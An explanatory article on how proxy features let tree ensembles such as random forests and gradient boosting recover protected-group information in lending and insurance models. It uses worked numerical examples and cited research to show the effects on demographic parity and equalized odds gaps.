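# Proxy features in tree ensembles: how they carry protected-group information and affect fairness

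## Protected groups, proxy features and tree ensembles

A proxy feature is an input to a predictive model that carries information about a person's protected group, such as their race or sex. Banks, employers and public agencies often remove race and sex from their data before training a model so that it will treat groups alike. Proxy features are a main reason this fails. They matter particularly in tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and can pick up group information spread over several features.

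*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank that trains a system to predict which loan applicants will have trouble repaying. The training data cover twenty years of lending and contain nothing about skin colour. In those data, people from one postcode often defaulted, so the system rates new applicants from that postcode as bad risks. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank's refusals fall mainly on one racial group.

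Leaving race out guarantees that two applicants who match on every remaining feature get the same score. But applicants of different races may seldom match this closely, and the guarantee holds no matter how those features are distributed across the groups.

### Protected attributes and their proxies

A protected attribute, usually written A, is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law or an organisation's policy restricts as a basis for treating people differently. A group-blind model is trained without A as an input, and a group-aware model is trained with it. Comparing outcomes between groups requires A, or an estimate of it, even when the model is group-blind.

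A feature can be a stronger or weaker proxy for A, which we can judge by comparing the group's share at each value of the feature with its base rate, meaning its share of the population. Suppose 30% of all applicants belong to the group. If the share is also 30% in every postcode, an applicant's postcode doesn't help predict membership, but it helps a good deal if the share is 80% in one postcode and 10% in another.

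A single feature can sometimes reveal a person's protected group. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) looked for such proxies in a widely used dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Nearly everyone listed as "husband" is male and nearly everyone listed as "wife" is female, so a model can infer their sex from this column almost as well as from a column for sex.

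A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal a person's group only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later became co-educational. Attending the school is weak evidence of a person's sex, since many of its graduates are women, and so is being above a certain age. But anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have done so when it admitted only boys must be a man. A reviewer who checks the features one at a time would pass both.

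Many features that are each weakly correlated with group membership can also reveal it in combination. *Classification*, a chapter of the fair machine learning textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit predicts gender poorly, but a whole browsing history contains many such features, and together they can classify gender quite accurately. The chapter argues that the protected attribute A is generally redundant in large feature sets, so training without it produces essentially the same model from the other features. Recovering group membership from the other features, either exactly or in probability, is called reconstruction.

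### Predictors that are relevant and also encode the group

Proxies are difficult to deal with because they are often useful for the task, so the bank would lose relevant information by deleting them. Barocas and Selbst (2014) explained why in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article that shaped much of the later legal debate. A criterion can be relevant to a sound decision and also reliably indicate group membership, because the quality the decision-maker wants is itself unevenly distributed, often as a result of past exclusion.

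*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes how Evolv, a company that sold software to employers with high staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Evolv knew that this distance could be highly correlated with race because US housing is racially segregated, so it dropped the feature. Other companies kept it for the same purpose. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected group to be worrisome, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

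*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the online lender Upstart, notes that the lending industry accepts credit scores even though they clearly differ between demographic groups, while features such as postcode, surname and occupation attract suspicion. Statistics can measure how much each of these features reveals about race, but the decision to tolerate some and not others rests on a judgement about their relevance and legitimacy.

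### How a decision tree reaches a decision

A decision tree is a sequence of tests on an applicant's features that ends in a prediction. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses several very small trees to show what a proxy looks like inside a model. In the paper's example, a bank decides on home loans using two features, the applicant's zip code and whether the applicant has expressed high or low interest in a loan. Two of the zip codes are predominantly black and two are predominantly white. Interest is independent of race.

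An applicant who lives in one of the two predominantly black zip codes and has expressed high interest is refused a loan. The first split, on zip code, puts her on the branch for the black areas, where the second split, on interest, leads to a refusal if interest is high. On the branch for the white areas, the split on interest is reversed, so an applicant with the same high interest gets the loan.

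This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. It also makes the proxy hard to detect from approval rates. If half of the applicants in each area express high interest, the bank approves half of the applicants in each area, and approval rates don't differ by race. Yet in the black areas, the bank has refused the applicants who expressed high interest and approved those who were less likely to take a loan.

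Datta and colleagues contrast this with a tree that also splits on zip code, but groups one black and one white area together on each side. One could still infer race from zip code, and zip code still determines the decision, but the tree's grouping is unrelated to race. This is the difference between having a proxy feature among the inputs, as both trees do, and proxy use, which occurs only in the masked tree. Proxy use means that some part of the trained model is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

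The training software tries the available features and cut-off points and keeps the split that best separates the outcomes. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of applicants in a branch who repaid. A branch in which half repaid has an impurity of 0.5. If a split on postcode divides it into two equal branches with repayment rates of 80% and 20%, the impurity in each falls to 0.32, and the software uses that split unless another feature gives a better one. It then repeats the search within each branch until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum number of applicants. Each branch ends in a leaf, where the prediction is the share of training applicants who repaid. The calculation does not use race, so the software chooses a feature that encodes race only if that feature gives the best separation between applicants who repaid and those who did not.

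### Random forests and gradient boosting

A single large tree is unstable, meaning a slightly different set of training applicants can produce quite different splits. Tree ensembles address this by combining many trees, which the two main kinds do in different ways.

A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred trees, each grown independently. The software trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original training set, so some applicants appear more than once and roughly 37% do not appear at all. At each split, it tests only a random subset of the features, often about the square root of their total number. The resampling and the restricted choice of features make the trees differ, and averaging cancels much of their individual error.

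Because each split can use only some of the features, a proxy such as postcode is unavailable at many splits. The software then chooses the best available feature, which may well correlate with postcode. Information about the protected group can therefore be spread across several features in hundreds of trees, so reading a few trees will not show how much of it the forest uses.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in turn, each one fitted to the error that the earlier ones have left. Suppose 70% of past borrowers repaid. The model starts by predicting 0.70 for everybody, which leaves an error of +0.30 for each borrower who repaid and −0.70 for each who defaulted. The software fits a small tree, perhaps with only a handful of splits, to these errors. If one leaf collects borrowers of whom only half repaid, their average error is −0.20. The software adds a fraction of this correction to the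 prediction, say a tenth, which moves these borrowers from 0.70 to 0.68. It then recomputes the errors and fits the next tree. In symbols,

F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + ν h_m(x),

where F_m is the model after m trees, h_m is the newest tree and ν is the fraction, known as the learning rate. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual software applies the same procedure to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

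Logistic regression, long the standard model in credit scoring, works on the log-odds as well, but it simply adds up weighted features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A linear model gives each feature one weight that applies to every applicant, so it cannot represent the masked loan tree of Datta and colleagues. In that tree, high interest raises the score in white areas and lowers it in black areas, so its weight would have to be both positive and negative. An analyst could add a column that multiplies the two features, but would need to suspect the interaction first. A tree with two levels of splits can represent the interaction without this preparation.

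Logistic regression can also use proxies. It can give a postcode a weight like any other feature, and its weighted sum is good at adding up faint hints like the Pinterest one. It differs from tree ensembles in how it handles complex proxies, where the information lies in the combination of features.

### Two gaps between groups

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. The equalized odds gap consists of the difference in their false negative rates and the difference in their false positive rates. When a single figure is needed, a common convention is to use the larger of the two. If "positive" means that an applicant would repay, a false negative is refusing someone who would have repaid, and a false positive is approving someone who then defaults. The *Classification* chapter warns that many credit models label default as the positive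 outcome, which swaps the two kinds of error and regularly causes confusion.

The table below shows the results of two invented approval rules for the same 200 applicants, 100 from each group. In Group 1, 60 applicants would repay, and in Group 2, 40 would, so the groups' base rates of repayment are 60% and 40%.

| Rule | Group | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Approval rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
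|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-error rule | 1 | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal-error rule | 2 | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal-approval rule | 1 | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equal-approval rule | 2 | 38 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 50% | 5% | 20% |

The equal-error rule has an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 12 percentage points. The equal-approval rule closes the demographic parity gap, but it refuses 30% of the creditworthy applicants in Group 1 and 5% of those in Group 2, an equalized odds gap of 25 percentage points. Both rules grant 100 loans and are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, so overall accuracy does not distinguish between them.

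The disagreement would arise with other numbers too. Suppose a rule approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would default, and these shares are the same in both groups. Its demographic parity gap is then (t − f) multiplied by the difference in base rates. Here the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case the rule does not distinguish good risks from bad ones.

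The *Classification* chapter points out that a company could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as it accepts both groups at the same rate. Requiring equal error rates avoids that problem, but it can make a model perform worse for some group than it otherwise could. It also treats the recorded outcome as a fair measure of merit, which it may not be where the records reflect past injustice. The chapter's argument for equal error rates is that they draw attention to who is harmed by mistakes.

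### Treatment and outcome in law

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes the grounds of a decision from its effects. Treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute is disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in the European Union. Using a proxy for the attribute can also qualify, in US law mainly when somebody chose the proxy with intent. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU law also covers a proxy used without intent if it is inextricably linked to the attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, though the decision-maker can generally defend the rule by showing that it is justified. The status of disparate impact in US lending is disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the credit rules in April 2026, according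 to the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002*, and two organisations challenged the change in court that October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

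## How tree ensembles recover group membership from other features

A group-blind model can depend on group membership even though nobody gave it the group or meant it to use one. The reason lies in what an accurate prediction is. For a person with features x, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome among everyone with those features, written E[Y | x]. If those people come from different groups, the average is a mixture:

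E[Y | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) E[Y | x, a].

Here P(a | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to group a, and E[Y | x, a] is the average outcome among people in group a with those features. Suppose 30% of borrowers in Group 1 default and 10% in Group 0, whatever their other features. If 80% of the borrowers with some combination of features belong to Group 1, the most accurate group-blind prediction for all of them is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. For a combination where 20% belong to Group 1, the prediction is 14%.

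Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use this identity to explain indirect discrimination by insurers. They call E[Y | x] the "unawareness price", the price an insurer charges after dropping the protected attribute. The insurer averages the claims of past customers with features x, and that average already reflects the mix of groups among them. The insurer never calculates P(a | x) and needs no record of anyone's group. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes this inference of group from features as implicit in the definition of the price. Two insurers can therefore charge the same person different prices because the mix of groups among customers with that person's features differs between them, even if the claims pattern within each group is identical at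 both.

With two groups, the identity becomes

E[Y | x] = E[Y | x, 0] + P(1 | x) × (E[Y | x, 1] − E[Y | x, 0]).

The group's share matters only in proportion to the difference in the last bracket. If members of both groups with the same features have the same average outcome, the bracket is zero and P(1 | x) drops out. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which expected claims equal one feature, X₁, while a second feature, X₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute but no effect on expected claims. The most accurate price is X₁ whether or not the insurer knows the attribute, so an accurate model does not need X₂, even though it is a strong proxy. Average prices still differ between groups because X₁ also has a small correlation with the attribute.

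At the other extreme, the features reveal the group completely, so P(1 | x) is always 0 or 1. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that if the group a is a function g(x) of the other features, then any rule f(x, a) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which uses only x. A flexible enough group-blind model can then match a group-aware one exactly. They consider it unlikely in practice that the other features reveal the group completely, but common that they reveal it partly.

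*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared several algorithms trained with and without the gender column of the 1994 census data, in which the values "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. Removing the column hardly changed accuracy or the disparity between men and women, and the survey concludes that the algorithms reconstructed gender from the other columns. That is plausible for these data, but removing gender would also change little if men and women with the same remaining features had similar incomes. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to check how well the remaining features predict gender, and whether men and women who match on them have different incomes.

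### Two features that reveal the group together

A tree can reconstruct group membership that a linear model misses. Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each group, with two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂. Each feature is "yes" for half of each group, so neither one alone helps predict a borrower's group. But the two features match for 90% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 0, so guessing "Group 1" when they match and "Group 0" when they differ is right 90% of the time. As before, 30% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 0 default, regardless of their feature values.

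| X₁ | X₂ | Borrowers in Group 1 | Borrowers in Group 0 | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 50 | 140 | 28% |
| No | No | 450 | 50 | 140 | 28% |
| Yes | No | 50 | 450 | 60 | 12% |
| No | Yes | 50 | 450 | 60 | 12% |

The default rates follow from the identity. Where the answers match, Group 1 makes up 90% of borrowers, so the default rate there is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%.

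A logistic regression on X₁ and X₂, with no interaction term, predicts a 20% default rate for everyone. Among the 1,000 borrowers with X₁ = yes, 140 + 60 = 200 defaulted. The figure is the same for X₁ = no and for both values of X₂, so training gives both features a weight of zero. No other weights would fit better. Because the model adds its terms, the log-odds it assigns to yes-yes and no-no must have the same total as those for yes-no and no-yes, but in the data the totals are −1.89 and −3.98.

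A tree that splits on X₁ and then on X₂ has no such restriction. It has a leaf for each row of the table, so it predicts 28% where the answers match and 12% where they differ. The mean prediction is 0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 12% = 26.4% for Group 1 and 13.6% for Group 0. These means differ by 12.8 percentage points, which is 64% of the 20-point difference between the groups' actual default rates. The features also explain 64% of the variance in group membership, since the correlation between matching answers and Group 1 is 0.8, and 0.8² = 0.64. These two percentages are equal whenever the model predicts E[Y | x] and the features are unrelated to the outcome within each group, as they are here.

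The effect on decisions is much larger. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it refuses 90% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 0. Any cut-off between 12% and 28% gives the same result. Within each group the answers are unrelated to default, so the lender also refuses 90% of the Group 1 borrowers who would have repaid, compared with 10% of those in Group 0. The demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap are both 80 points.

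The tree improves the lender's accuracy only slightly. The mean squared error falls from 0.160 with the logistic model to about 0.154 with the tree, and would be 0.150 if the lender knew each borrower's group. The tree's predictions are also far off for borrowers whose answers are unusual for their group. It predicts a 12% risk of default for a Group 1 borrower whose answers differ, when the true risk is 30%, and a 28% risk for a Group 0 borrower whose answers match, when the true risk is 10%.

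### When greedy trees miss the pattern

The tree above splits on X₁ first, but the usual training procedure has no basis for choosing that split. Searching all possible trees is computationally infeasible, so the software works greedily, choosing one split at a time by its immediate gain. Before any split, the default rate is 20% and the Gini impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting on X₁ leaves both values unchanged in each branch. Only the next split, on X₂, lowers the average impurity, to 0.307.

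Requiring a minimum gain from each split can therefore stop the tree at the start, leaving it with the same 20% prediction as the logistic model. In XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting library, this minimum is called gamma and defaults to zero. Even with a minimum of zero, software that splits only when the gain is positive will not split data as perfectly balanced as the table. A reply in the XGBoost user forum thread *Is that possible to fit a xor problem with xgboost?* confirms this and recommends constructing new features that avoid the problem. Pruning, which cuts a tree back after it has grown, can also remove the pattern, since four leaves reduce the impurity by only 0.013 in total.

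Real samples are seldom perfectly balanced, so one feature will show a slight gain by chance. The software will split on it, and the next split will find the rest of the pattern. This works well with two yes-or-no features but less well with continuous ones, where the software must also choose a cut-off. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that on a continuous version of this pattern, the greedy procedure picks its first cut-off at random. A two-level tree then almost always makes some errors, though it would make none if forced to cut first in the middle. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) shows that in large samples the first cut fits only noise and is likely to fall near the edge of the feature's range, where it separates a handful of people from the rest.

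The pattern is harder to find when there are more irrelevant features. Suppose the lender has 16 independent yes-or-no features, and only X₁ and X₂ have any connection with default. Each feature is equally likely to show the largest gain by chance, so the tree splits first on one of these two in 2 cases out of 16. The probability that it uses at least one of them within the first five splits along a path is 54%, and once it has, the next split can pick up the pattern. With 500 features, the probability is 2%. Each level also roughly halves the number of borrowers in a branch, so by the time the tree reaches the right pair, it may have too few borrowers to distinguish 28% from 12%.

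Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved a general version of this result for independent, evenly split yes-or-no features. If the outcome depends only on whether two features match, the number of training examples a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with the number of features. They call this a "chicken and egg problem", since splitting on X₁ or X₂ shows no gain until the tree has split on the other. The best possible tree would need a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so the greedy search can miss a pattern that the data contain. Random forests have the same limitation. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) likewise argues that when other features are available, the standard splitting rule will rarely choose the interacting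 pair.

Most real proxies are probably easier to find than this pair. In the example of the former boys' school, attendance and age are each weak evidence of a person's sex, so if sex is related to the outcome, splitting on either one alone will usually produce some gain. That gain gives the greedy search a starting point, but detecting a weak signal may take a lot of data. In the proof by Tan and colleagues, the minimum number of examples rises with the inverse square of the signal, so a signal half as strong requires four times as many. A tree ensemble trained on a few thousand applicants may therefore miss a complex proxy that the same software would use if trained on a few million.

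Developers can also unintentionally make the pattern easier to find. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) proposes adding the product of every pair of features as a new input, which for 16 features means 120 extra columns. If the lender codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the product of X₁ and X₂ is +1 exactly when the answers match. This turns the complex proxy into a single column that predicts the group with 90% accuracy, and a greedy tree will use it for the first split.

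A boosted model whose trees each make only one split cannot represent the pattern, however many trees it has. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that a boosted model's prediction is a sum over its trees. Each one-split tree uses only one feature, so the sum is a function of X₁ plus a function of X₂, and the model has the same restriction as the logistic model.

### How linear models absorb group information

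The logistic model failed in the example because of the columns the lender gave it. If the lender adds an interaction term, the model becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.94 − 1.05 X₁ − 1.05 X₂ + 2.10 X₁X₂,

with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. It now predicts 28% and 12% for the same borrowers as the tree. A logistic model with a separate indicator for each postcode is equally able to reconstruct a group that lives in particular areas, because it can fit each postcode's own default rate. At the default rates in the example, it would predict 26% in a postcode where Group 1 makes up 80% of borrowers and 12% where it makes up 10%, as a tree with enough splits on postcode would.

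Linear models also absorb group information through ordinary weights. The standard result, called the omitted-variable formula, describes what happens when an analyst leaves the group out of a linear regression on a feature x. The weight on x becomes

b̂ = b + β × Cov(x, A) / Var(x).

Here b is the feature's own effect, β is the effect of belonging to the group, and the fraction is the slope of group membership on the feature, or how much the group's share changes when x rises by one unit. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) calls what features such as zip codes and credit scores pick up from omitted characteristics "proxy effects".

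Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, describes an invented society where everyone earns a base of 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants earn 500 less. She fits a regression on education alone to ten people, five of them immigrants, and gets a base of 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The weight on education is 28 too high because the share of immigrants in her data falls by about 5.6 percentage points with each extra year of education, and −500 × −0.056 = 28. The error has the same sign as this product (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026), which is positive here because immigrants earn less and their share falls with education.

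Immigrants in Žliobaitė's data average 4 years of education and natives average 6.6. At the true rate of 100 per year of education, this difference alone would put their mean predictions 260 apart, but the fitted regression puts them 333 apart. The extra 73 is the part of the 500 penalty that the regression reproduced through education, without using ethnicity. Žliobaitė points out that more data will not correct the error, since it disappears only if the penalty is zero or education is unrelated to ethnicity.

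The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression. With several features, the slopes come from a regression of group membership on all of them together, so many weak correlations can add up. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson show how this complicates an audit with an example in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. One term of a regression strongly influences the output but is only weakly associated with the protected attribute, while another is strongly associated with the attribute but has little influence. Neither counts as a proxy by itself, but the second term plus 70% of the first is both influential and associated with the attribute.

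The formula also explains why the logistic model captured no group information in the running example. The slope of group membership is zero on both X₁ and X₂, and a linear model without interaction terms can capture only the part of P(a | x) that follows a straight-line trend in each column. Trees can also capture the rest, provided the search for splits finds it.

### Groups that cluster in one band of a feature

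A feature with a zero slope can still carry a good deal of information about the group if the group's members cluster at both ends of its range or in one band in the middle. Suppose borrowers are split equally among low, middle and high values of a feature, and Group 1 makes up 70%, 10% and 70% of the three bands. Its overall share is 50%, as before. If 30% of Group 1 and 10% of other borrowers default, the default rates in the three bands are 24%, 12% and 24%.

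If the bands are evenly spaced, a logistic model with one weight for this feature predicts 20% for everyone, since the rate falls and then rises by the same amount. A tree can isolate the middle band with two splits on the same feature. Unlike in the two-feature example, the greedy search works here because the first split already improves the fit, separating the low band, with a default rate of 24%, from the other two, with a combined rate of 18%. Boosted one-split trees can also find the middle band, because a sum of steps on one feature can take any shape. The resulting mean predictions are 23.2% for Group 1 and 16.8% for Group 0.

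The correlation between the feature and the group would be zero, so a reviewer who relied on correlation would pass the feature. The reviewer could detect the proxy by comparing the group's share in each band with its overall share. Linear models can also use such a proxy if the developer splits the feature into bands and gives each band its own weight, as is common in credit scorecards.

The default rates alone don't show why the tree gives the middle band a lower risk. Borrowers with middle values might be safer in both groups, in which case the tree has found a relation that the straight line missed. Or the feature might be irrelevant to default within each group, as it is here, and useful only as a sign of who belongs to Group 1. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), which studied the question with US mortgage data, calls the first flexibility and the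 second triangulation. Either could produce the same tree. To tell them apart, an analyst has to compare default rates across the bands within each group, which requires data on group membership.

### Substitution among redundant proxies

Large datasets often contain several proxies, such as postcode, distance to the nearest branch and school attended, that carry much the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) observes that policymakers may expect developers to find and delete strong proxies. However, deleting one proxy may achieve little if the model can use another in its place.

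In a random forest, substitution is built into the training. With 16 features, the software typically draws 4 at random for each split, so any particular feature is available at 4/16 = 25% of splits. If three of the features are interchangeable proxies, the chance that a draw misses all of them is

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.39,

so at least one is available at about 61% of splits. Suppose the developer deletes one of the three and the software still draws 4 features from the remaining 15. At least one proxy is then available at 48% of splits. After a second deletion the figure is 29%, slightly higher than the 25% for a single proxy among 16 features, because there are now fewer features to draw from. The forest loses its access to the group only when the last proxy goes.

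The random draws also affect how important each proxy appears. Chen, He and colleagues consider two identical features in *Understand your dataset with XGBoost*. Each tree in a forest picks between them at random, so each feature gets about half the importance. They warn that with ten such features, it is even harder to notice that the information matters. If three interchangeable proxies together account for 30% of a forest's total importance, each will show about 10%, and a reviewer may dismiss all three as minor.

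The random draws of features may also improve fairness. In *Fair Forests*, Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018) trained single trees and random forests on credit, income and hospital-stay data. They found that the forests appeared fairer than the single trees and attributed this to averaging combined with random feature selection. One possible reason is that a dominant proxy is missing from most draws, which forces many trees to rely on other features. This protection should be much weaker if the data contain good substitutes for that proxy. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of averaging.

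Gradient boosting treats redundant proxies differently when it considers every feature at every split. Once the earlier trees have used the information in one proxy, an identical copy has nothing to add. Chen and colleagues therefore expect nearly all the importance to fall on one of the two, though they caution that it is not always so simple in practice. According to a reply in the course forum thread *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, scikit-learn's histogram-based version of boosting always picks the feature it examines first, so the choice can depend on column order.

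In a boosted model, one proxy can rank at the top of the importance table while its duplicates score near zero. If the developer deletes the top proxy and retrains, a duplicate takes its place and the predictions barely change. When proxies overlap only in part, the errors that remain after the model has used the strongest one may still be related to group information that only the others carry. Later trees can recover that information by splitting on the other proxies. Three partial proxies may then all appear in the model, each with a different share of the information about the group.

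XGBoost uses all features by default, since its parameter listing on OpenML shows every column-sampling ratio set to 1. Developers can lower these ratios, and must lower at least one to train a random forest with XGBoost. A boosted model trained with lower ratios will sometimes have to build a tree or make a split without the proxy it would otherwise use, and it will then use a substitute, as a random forest does.

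## Measuring what a new feature does to the gap between groups

Adding a feature to a model can widen or narrow the gap between groups. In the running example, adding X₂ to a tree that already has X₁ raises the gap in refusal rates from 0 to 80 percentage points. But a feature that reveals the group just as clearly can narrow the gap if it gives the lender information about people it could not previously assess. The direction depends on the features the model already has, so an analyst has to train the model with and without the new feature and compare the results.

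### One rent record and two credit scores

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past applicants, 100 in Group A and 100 in Group B, and 50 in each group repaid. The credit score it uses is high for the 50 repayers in Group A and low for everyone else, including all of Group B, perhaps because few people in that group have ever had a bank loan. Only a third of the 150 people with low scores repaid, so a model that approves anyone more likely than not to repay refuses all of them. It approves 50% of Group A and nobody in Group B.

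The lender then buys records of regular rent payments. In Group B, 45 repayers and 5 non-repayers have such a record, and nobody in Group A does. Since 90% of these 50 people repaid, the model now approves them all, and the approval rate is 50% in both groups. The gap in true positive rates (the share of repayers who get a loan) falls from 100 points to 10. The gap in false positive rates rises from 0 to 10 points, because 5 non-repayers in Group B now get loans.

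A rent record reveals with certainty that its holder belongs to Group B. If a reviewer had banned every feature that reveals the group, the lender would have kept refusing everyone in Group B.

Suppose a second lender has the same 200 applicants but uses a score based on bank statements. In each group, this score is high for 40 of the 50 repayers and for 10 of the 50 others, so there is no gap. The second lender buys the same rent records. Within Group B, these records are equally common at high and low scores, so they again cover 90% of repayers and 10% of the others. The most accurate model approves everyone who has a high score or a rent record.

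| Features | Approval rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 50%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 75% |
| First score and rent record | 50%, 50% | 100%, 90% | 0%, 10% | 95% |
| Second score | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80% |
| Second score and rent record | 50%, 63% | 80%, 98% | 20%, 28% | 82.5% |

The rent record makes both models more accurate, but with the second score it also opens an 18-point gap in true positive rates, this time in favour of Group B.

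### Why a feature is not fair or unfair by itself

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that for any feature in a wide class, they can construct a population and two sets of other features such that adding the feature to one set raises equalized-odds unfairness and adding it to the other lowers it. They measure this unfairness as the average of the gaps between groups in false negative and false positive rates.

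The theorem requires at least two values of the feature to each occur among both the qualified and the unqualified members of both groups. It also requires that no combination of feature value, group and outcome identify a single person. The rent record fails the first condition because nobody in Group A has one, so the theorem covers features that reveal less than the rent record does. The reversal can even happen with a feature that is uncorrelated with both the group and the outcome.

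The proof relies on errors that offset each other. Suppose each group has 50 repayers, and a model rejects 10 of them in each group because their features match those of a larger number of non-repayers. Both false negative rates are 20%, so there is no gap. If a new feature distinguishes only Group A's ten rejected repayers from the non-repayers, Group A's rate falls to zero and a gap of 20 points opens. If the original features had already distinguished Group B's ten, the same new feature would have closed a gap of 20 points.

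The theorem shows that such populations exist but not how common they are. It also concerns the most accurate classifier possible with each set of features, which training a tree ensemble may not produce, as the previous section explained.

The effect of a feature also depends on the user's aims. The reversal applies to a user who wants only accuracy. Lechner and colleagues contrast this user with a malicious one, who wants to discriminate, and with one who is looking for a fair rule.

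An extra feature can never reduce the greatest harm a malicious user can do, since the user can ignore it, but it can greatly increase that harm. In one of the paper's examples, eight people have two yes-or-no features, and no rule based on either feature alone is unfair by the equalized-odds measure. But the two answers match for everyone in one group and differ for everyone in the other, so a malicious user with both features can approve one whole group and refuse the other. In the running example, the answers follow this pattern for 90% of people.

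A user who wants a fair model can also ignore the extra feature, so adding it never removes an option. In a second example with eight people, neither feature alone predicts the outcome better than a coin toss, but the two features have the same value for everyone who is qualified and different values for everyone who is not. A rule that uses both can avoid all errors, which leaves no gap in error rates. Deleting features can therefore protect applicants from a malicious lender, but it can also prevent a well-meaning lender from using its fairest rule.

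### A more accurate model with more unequal results

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, give an example in which a new feature makes the most accurate classifier less fair to individuals. They assign each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for a favourable decision they did not deserve and 0 for a refusal when they deserved approval. They then measure how unequal these benefits are with an index from economics:

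(1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1],

where bᵢ is one person's benefit, μ is the mean benefit and n is the number of people. The index is zero when everyone receives the same benefit.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants deserve a loan and the model has no feature that distinguishes them. The most accurate rule approves everyone and makes 100 errors, all of them undeserved loans. A new feature then separates out 180 people, of whom 89 deserve a loan. (The paper uses 200 people here, but its figures would then leave 801 deserving applicants among the other 800.) Because fewer than half of the 180 deserve a loan, the most accurate rule now refuses them all. It makes 98 errors: 89 undeserved refusals and 9 undeserved loans.

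The model's accuracy has risen by 0.2 percentage points, while the index has risen from 0.037 to 0.054. The index measures inequality between individuals, regardless of group. But if most of the 89 people belonged to one group, the new feature would also create a gap in false negative rates between groups.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts, which helps to explain why a gap changes. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Bias, in its statistical sense, is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction, over many possible training samples, differs from the best one. Variance is the error that arises because each training sample produces a somewhat different model. The gap between two groups is then

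|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance in each group. This holds for mean squared error and, with some adjustments to how the noise and variance count, for false positive and false negative rates.

The first lender's score was the same for everyone in Group B, so even the best possible prediction was wrong for half of them. This error was noise, which neither a better algorithm nor more records of the same kind could have reduced. Adding the rent record reduced it to 10%. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without new information or a deliberate increase in bias or variance.

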